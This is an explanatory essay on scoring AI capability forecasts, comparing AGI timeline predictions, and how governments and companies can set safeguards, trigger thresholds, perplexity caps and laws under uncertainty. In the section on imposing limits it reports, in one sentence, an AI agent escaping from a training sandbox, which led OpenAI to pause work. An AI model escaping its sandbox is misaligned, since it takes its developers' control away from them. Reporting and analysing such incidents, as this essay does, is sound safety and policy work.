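For yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic rule sets a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whether the answer turns out to be yes or no.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. The superforecasters' logarithmic penalty was −ln(0.023), or 3.77, and the experts' was −ln(0.086), or 2.45.

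If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters' penalty would have been 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the less confident forecasters. Their extra confidence would have saved them 0.07, but because AI did win gold, it added 1.32 to their penalty. They would have to be right on about 20 similar questions to make up for it. Being more confident improved their expected score only if the true chance of a gold was below about 5%.

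The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. Bouchard's forecast of well under 0.1% for AGI by 2032 will receive a penalty of more than 6.9 if AGI arrives by then. If it doesn't, the penalty will be only about 0.1 lower than for a forecast of 10%. Another common rule, which squares the error, hardly distinguishes unlikely events from nearly impossible ones. If the event happens, the penalty is 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 1.00 for a forecast of one in 100,000.

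The harsher rule makes sense when people will rely on the forecast. A gambler who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecasts loses everything if something they gave no chance happens. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, either, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

### Forecasts that are still open

Several well-known forecasts of very capable AI are still open in December 2026, and at first sight they are decades apart.

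| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

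Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg called the estimate provisional. He defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI would be able to do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

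The LEAP panel's definition is much more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a publicly sold system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An AI that could do all this inside one company's laboratory, at 50 times the cost of a person, wouldn't count.

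The 2050 median also has a condition attached. It assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts were really giving AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. They gave a 25% chance by 2039 under the same condition, or about 20% without it. (Multiplying the medians of two separate answers is only approximate.)

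The AI Futures Project's forecast is instead conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down substantially. Its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI could reach this milestone while still being poor at law or accounting.

Part of the gap also comes from when the forecasts were made. The LEAP experts answered in the spring, before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem and METR reported on Anthropic's progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

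### Different questions and different beliefs

The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that people often call by the same name. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. People then put it into widely used products. Later, it measurably changes outcomes such as productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

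People who define their terms the same way can still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Erdil how likely it was that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

They differ mainly over a software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop in AI research keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not speed up progress a great deal. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that it will run for long. Measuring how much research a company gets from the same chips might settle this disagreement, but defining AGI more carefully wouldn't.

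The outcome in 2029 won't show who is the better forecaster either, because the difference in penalties will be too small. Under the logarithmic rule, if such AI arrives, the penalty will be 1.61 for a forecast of 20% and 0.69 for one of 50%. If it doesn't, the penalties will be 0.22 and 0.69. Erdil's predictions for 2027 offer an earlier check. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

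### Writing a question that somebody can settle

The October 2026 State of AI Report ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade it. The report's editors are stricter with other predictions. They grade every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest, and they counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as complete successes.

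Carlini makes the same complaint about claims in public argument such as "AIs can never reason", which can't be refuted. The claim that "an AI will never beat a human at Go" was specific enough to test, and it proved false. He would replace "as smart as PhDs" with a prediction that AI will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. A usable forecasting question also needs a closing date, a named source for the answer, and a rule for settling the question if that source stops publishing.

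Sarma and colleagues note that prediction sites have to choose a precise outcome they can verify, and this is usually narrower and easier to reach than what people mean by AGI. The sites' dates are therefore probably too early for AGI in the broader sense. LEAP instead asks whether most of a panel will agree that AGI exists. This avoids some of the problem, but the panel's standards may change in the meantime.

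### Building the range

A sensible range starts from the latest measurement and the current trend. The forecaster then asks what could break the trend in either direction. Say that the longest measured time horizon is 16 hours and someone wants a 90% interval for a year from now. The probabilities here are invented:

| What happens | Probability | Horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress almost stops | 10% | About 16 hours |
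| It doubles every 7 months | 35% | About 52 hours |
| It doubles every 3.6 months | 45% | About 160 hours |
| AI research speeds up and the doubling time halves | 10% | About 1,600 hours |

The bottom 5% of outcomes all lie in the first row and the top 5% in the last, so the 90% interval runs from about 16 to 1,600 hours. A forecaster who took 160 hours and added a bit on either side would have missed both breaks. (For a quantity that grows like this, it's better to apply the interval penalty to the number of doublings, about 6.6 here, because otherwise the top end swamps everything else.)

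It also helps to write down in advance what would change your mind, since almost any result can seem expected in hindsight. Sarma and colleagues suggest that longer timelines need revising if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If a forecaster had given such a model 80% of their trust and a faster alternative 20%, and the alternative had given the result a 30% chance, the new weights would be 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Trust in the original model would then fall from 80% to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%.

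Lifland and colleagues then compared several simple methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods used data about one company, Anthropic, and would all be wrong if those data were misleading.

### When there is nothing to count

A forecaster has no trend or similar past event to start from on some questions, such as how governments would react to an AI that outperformed every human expert. The forecaster can still give a probability, but its second digit would be meaningless. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating such forecasts as scenarios. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

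Scenario writers usually begin by listing the forces that could change the outcome. The think tank Centre for Future Generations started its AI scenarios with 25 of these, following a method that climate researchers and the oil company Shell also use. Listing the forces first makes it harder for writers to tell only the story they already believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They also wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point.

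Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. A story that depends on ten developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Scenarios therefore help people find out what they haven't prepared for, but are a poor way to judge likelihood. Probabilities work better where there are past cases to count, as with benchmark scores.

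### Combining forecasts and revising them

Taking the median of many forecasts made the 2022 tournament's predictions more accurate, but averaging the endpoints of forecasters' intervals can hide their disagreement. If three people give 90% intervals of 10 to 30, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90, averaging the endpoints gives 40 to 60, which is as narrow as each original interval. Averaging the three full probability distributions with equal weight instead gives a 90% interval of roughly 10 to 90.

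The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to AGI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He argues that when experts go on disagreeing, most people should have a broad distribution that covers both short and long timelines. Experts with better records should get more weight, but so far nobody has a record of predicting AGI.

Forecasters can set the dates for revising their forecasts in advance, so that they don't revise only when the news suits them. Carlini offered to email readers their answers every January until 2030. The AI Futures Project aims to revise its forecasts every quarter. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the dates hardly changed, but the forecasters used a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5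 2026 Timelines Update* that they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace them.

A forecaster whose revisions keep going in the same direction is probably reacting too little each time. If they expect to lower an estimate again next quarter, they already have a reason to lower it now. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

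### What AI forecasters add

AI can now do some of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from July 2026 on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction sites, which often concern one-off events. Looking up past figures helps a great deal with the data-series questions. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first named entry to rank above the median superforecaster on the prediction-site questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts before another model checks the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

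The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. The margins of error also overlap, which fits a tie better than a win for AI.

Software that only matches superforecasters is still useful, because it can forecast thousands of questions every night and revise its forecasts whenever the news changes. It could also answer the same question under different assumptions, such as with and without a new law. But running the same model 50 times gives much less information than asking 50 people, because the runs share most of their mistakes. The software's track record also comes from questions that closed within months, so it is little evidence of how well the software can forecast AGI in 2040. And superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more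 than experts have, so matching them on this subject is a modest achievement.

### Are wide intervals a way of avoiding the question?

Some forecasters give a wide range, such as "somewhere between 2027 and 2065", just to avoid being wrong, and an impatient reader may suspect this or feel that the range is no answer at all. But the interval penalty always increases with width, so someone who always answers "0 to 100" will score worse than anyone who knows something and states it honestly.

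A wide range can also rule out a good deal. Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. This contradicts anyone who is sure that such AI is coming next year or that it is decades away. Ord also stresses that broad uncertainty doesn't permit people to do as they like. Forecasters can make the range more useful by giving probabilities for several dates within it, because someone deciding on a ten-year project needs to know the chance of AGI within ten years more than the earliest and latest dates in the range.

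A wide interval is a mistake when the forecaster knows enough to narrow it. A record score can't fall, so once a model has scored 94% on a benchmark, a forecast of next year's record should run from 94 to 100. A forecaster who says "0 to 100" out of modesty is ignoring the existing record. A range can also be wide only because the question is vague. If "2027 to 2050" covers both Legg's minimal AGI and LEAP's cheap, commercially available version, the forecaster should treat them as separate questions and give a narrower range for each.

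Overly cautious forecasters are harder to detect than overconfident ones. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the outcome 15 times out of 15 may still be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have that record about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) if the questions are independent. The chance of 30 out of 30 is only about 4%, so a forecaster with that record should probably give narrower ranges.

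## How should governments and companies decide without a reliable upper bound?

Even if the longest time horizon a year from now could be anything from 16 to 1,600 hours, a government has to choose which rules to write this year, and an AI company has to choose whether to start its next training run.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Car makers had designed engines that needed the additive, so removing it also meant dealing with the engines.

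AI models' abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may therefore lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". For example, if a 2019 law had restricted text generators as large as GPT-2, it would now cover models that run on a phone. But legislators who wait can't count on reacting quickly later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

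Whether to buy a safeguard now or wait for a warning depends partly on how likely the danger is and how likely a warning is to come in time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster that models have a 5% chance of becoming able to cause. If they never become able to cause it, waiting costs nothing. If they do, waiting costs $10 million with a timely warning and $1 billion without one. Waiting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 81%. If the chance of the dangerous ability is 1%, waiting costs no more on average than acting now, even if no warning would come in time.

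Two people can agree about how bad a disaster would be and still disagree about whether to act now, because one of them expects plenty of warning.

### Waiting for evidence

The best argument for waiting is that people have often feared the wrong things. A government that had regulated AI in 2023 based on the fears of the time might have focused on election deepfakes and overlooked what chatbots say to suicidal teenagers.

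In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base AI rules on scientific evidence, but they don't recommend waiting for it before acting. They want policy to help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticise calls for evidence-based policy in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by asking for more research. They argue that governments will neglect risks that are hard to study if they demand strong evidence before acting, and that AI companies hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to require companies to document and report what they do.

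The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend that governments make companies produce evidence, and they differ mainly over what to do while it is still missing. METR's study of Anthropic's research shows why this matters. The most informative evidence existed, but legislators couldn't read it because Anthropic had redacted it.

Three American states have passed laws that produce some of this evidence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes New York's requirements and compares them with California's and Illinois's. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

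| State | Law | In force from | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

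A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. Auditors with inside access can check this too, though an audit may reveal little about whether the promise was good enough. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come after something has gone wrong, and a company that monitors its models badly will detect fewer incidents to report.

The laws also have to define which models they cover. California's definition starts at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less computation than that to train, many of them far less. These include models that were ahead of all others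 when they were released. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still falls under the law, but it may not have to publish reports on new models below it. In choosing 10²⁶, legislators in effect assumed that a model below that threshold wouldn't be very dangerous.

### Agreeing in advance what will count

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a way to prepare without settling the argument about timing. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to prevent ordinary users from getting that help.

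A trigger threshold is the ability level at which a safeguard takes effect. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks LLMs are about to stall expects them never to reach the threshold, and so expects to give up little by agreeing, while someone who expects rapid progress gets a safeguard that takes effect earlier if the models improve faster.

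However, this approach depends on noticing the ability in time, and tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A threshold also works only if the company keeps its promise when it could gain by breaking it.

### How early the alarm has to sound

Safeguards take time to build, so a threshold has to sit below the level that is actually dangerous. If safeguards take L months and the ability doubles every d months, the right place for the trigger is

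trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 100 hours, and safeguards take eight months to develop. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about 2.2 times in that period, so work on the safeguards has to start when the time horizon is about 21 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, work can start at about 45 hours.

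| Assumptions | Doublings before safeguards are ready | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 1.1 | 45 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 2.2 | 21 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months, with a test only every 3 months | 3.1 | 12 hours |
| Doubles every 1.8 months because AI speeds up research | 4.4 | 5 hours |

The third row allows for a model that crosses the line just after a test, so nobody finds out for three months. Measurement error lowers the trigger further. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, the trigger falls from 21 hours to 9.

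A company that sets the trigger at 50 hours because half the dangerous level seems prudent will have 3.6 months left at the faster rate, so its safeguards will be 4.4 months late. It can then pause until they are ready or continue without them.

A trigger at 5 hours would probably go off long before it was needed, and people may stop taking it seriously. Shortening the lead time is often better. If a company has already prepared most of the safeguard and needs only two months to finish it, the trigger at the 3.6-month rate can rise from 21 hours to 68. Starting early on the slow parts, such as hiring security staff, lets the company put off the expensive decisions until it knows more.

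Sarma and colleagues suggest basing each action on the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what models can do, while changes in support for workers can wait until effects on jobs have been measured. This makes sense because a government can expand unemployment benefits after people lose their jobs, but it can't recover a stolen model. They also think yearly assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s.

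### What Anthropic did with its commitments

Anthropic was one of the first companies to adopt thresholds of this kind, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

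A serious argument against pausing alone is that a rival may then build powerful AI with worse results. A reader discussing *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this with a hypothetical company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. For that company, stopping alone is a bad bet. But every company can believe this about itself. If two rivals both do, both keep going, and at least one of them is wrong.

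In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it based this on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before.

The lead-time calculation implies that a company should act on what it expects, because waiting to observe the dangerous ability leaves too little time. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score, so a company could avoid declaring a threshold met by saying it doesn't expect the ability soon. Published measurements would make this harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the research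 AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A figure rising this fast could pass 50%, the point at which Sarma and colleagues would revise long timelines, before the next yearly review. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and verify such figures.

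On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, so the company was partly following his advice. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

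Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. The AI Futures Project's forecasters modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which may explain much of why six weeks of delay would postpone those capabilities by only a few days.

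If a full six weeks of progress were lost at a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would be about 23% less capable on any later date than they would otherwise have been. Losing three days would make them under 2% less capable. The delay therefore limits capability very little, but it could still be very useful if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

### Imposing a limit

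If nobody can find an upper bound, developers or governments can try to create one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

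An agreement like this addresses the 80%-and-60% problem because a cautious company no longer loses its place to a careless one. When an agent escaped from a training sandbox (the sealed-off system where a model practises) in September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models without such an agreement, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty.

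OpenAI does suggest a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. (The measure has nothing to do with the search company of the same name.) If a model always gives a probability of one quarter to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, because it is as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. In general,

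perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. The logarithm of perplexity is the same kind of prediction error as L in the scaling law given earlier, and researchers also call it the pretraining loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values that OpenAI released. The company measured them on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. The last column assumes the usual natural logarithm.

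| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training computation because it accounts for more efficient training methods. A developer that finds such a method can get a much better model from the same 10²⁶ operations, but that model will have a lower perplexity. Developers can also predict the loss fairly well before a long training run, so they could tell whether a planned model would cross the limit.

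Nobody can tell from the numbers where to draw that line, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models that do original mathematics. A regulator who wanted to stop just short of some dangerous ability would have to guess whether that ability appears at 0.69 or 0.72.

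### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do, and it's easy to game. A limit on loss would also push companies to put even more effort into reinforcement learning.

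OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they were released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems and work as agents, mostly through post-training. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of this progress.

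Companies normally want the best score they can get, but a cap would give them a reason to game the test by scoring worse. A company could, for example, leave the kind of text that the test uses out of its training data, and the model would then predict the test badly while improving at everything else. Comparing companies is also difficult. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Some of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact. Toby Ord raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

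In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights, scores on the Epoch index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that it does, especially if a cap led everyone to work harder on post-training. That extra work, which is Kaplan's third objection, would make a cap slow progress less than this estimate suggests.

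Perplexity is still useful. A cap that halves the speed of progress lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, which moves the trigger in the earlier example from 21 hours to 46. But such a cap slows progress without setting an upper bound on what a model can do.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, which requires defining what counts as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. Counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but it would restrict safety research. They prefer to exempt some activities and count doubtful cases as capability work.

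### Who could enforce it?

Amodei also wants a legal speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this limit among five elements that Amodei thinks any federal law should contain, along with risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

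In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

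Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. For the limits to apply by the time models reached a dangerous time horizon, Congress would have to pass the law when models were at about 3% of that level.

An American limit would also not apply to developers in other countries. Amodei thinks that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that stopping AI development is infeasible. Lifland instead thinks the United States should pause soon and try to negotiate an international deal, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than its short lead allows. If the talks failed, he would have the country resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

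They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or so of careful work is enough, one country can accept the delay. If the work takes ten years, a national limit on the pace of AI development mainly changes which country builds superintelligent AI first, unless the limit helps bring about an international agreement.

### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand a failure or an attack, whatever caused it. Hospitals can keep paper procedures for when their computers fail, and banks can check large transfers by calling the customer back on a known number.

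The main advantage is that nobody has to know what models will be able to do next. For example, governments adopted the new cryptographic standards because of quantum computers, but the standards also turned out to be unaffected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Organisations that had already switched were therefore protected from a threat they hadn't planned for.

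That protection was expensive and partly a matter of luck. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. And the same models might have found a weakness in the new standards instead.

Resilience is weakest against harms that spread too fast for anyone to respond or that can't be reversed. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would reduce deaths in an epidemic, but they can't bring back the people who die. Resilience also takes a long time to build, so the lead-time problem applies here too. A safeguard that takes eight months to build needs a warning at a fifth of the dangerous level, and a ten-year programme has to begin without any warning.

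### What a false alarm would cost

People often ask what preparing for powerful AI will cost if the fear of it proves false. That could happen in two ways. Progress might stall before AI gains the abilities people fear, or AI might gain them and do little harm.

| Measure | Cost if progress stalls | Cost if progress continues harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and audits | Staff time and paperwork | The same |
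| Trigger thresholds | Mostly the cost of testing | Unneeded safeguards and some delayed models |
| Resilience | Money, partly repaid by protection from other threats | The same |
| Limit on ability or pace | Very little, if models never reach the limit | Delayed benefits, and perhaps a lost lead |

If the sceptics are right that LLMs are near their peak, society would lose almost nothing by limiting how capable they are allowed to be, because models wouldn't reach the limit anyway. Society would lose the most from a limit if AI turns out to be both powerful and safe.

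Delaying all of AI's economic benefits by a year costs about one year's worth of the eventual gain, so the cost depends on how useful AI becomes. By Acemoglu's estimate, it is somewhat more than $200 billion for the United States. If AI eventually adds 7% to output, the cost is ten times as much, and some people will also die of illnesses that faster AI development would have helped cure. These are good reasons not to impose a strict limit when the evidence is weak, but much weaker reasons to oppose incident reports, which cost little and also help with harms that chatbots cause today.

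Protecting model weights from thieves, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and letting outside researchers test models are also worth doing even if progress stops tomorrow, because current models are already useful to criminals and people already make mistakes with dangerous organisms. But screening delays some legitimate research, and tighter security makes it harder for a company's own staff to do their jobs.

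Thresholds are also worth having in either case, provided the tests are conducted honestly and someone outside the company can see the results. Limits on pace are useful only if progress continues and is dangerous, so the case for them depends much more on the forecasts. That case is strongest if governments prepare the legal powers and measurement methods now and decide later whether to use them. Preparing a limit costs far less than imposing one, and it cuts most of the 18 months from the lead time.

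Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct also applies to organisations that only use AI. A hospital that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have needed many years to replace them. A software company unsure how many junior programmers it will need in 2031 can hire fewer each year without stopping altogether. It will have paid a few unnecessary salaries if models keep improving, but it will still have people who can train the next group if models stall.
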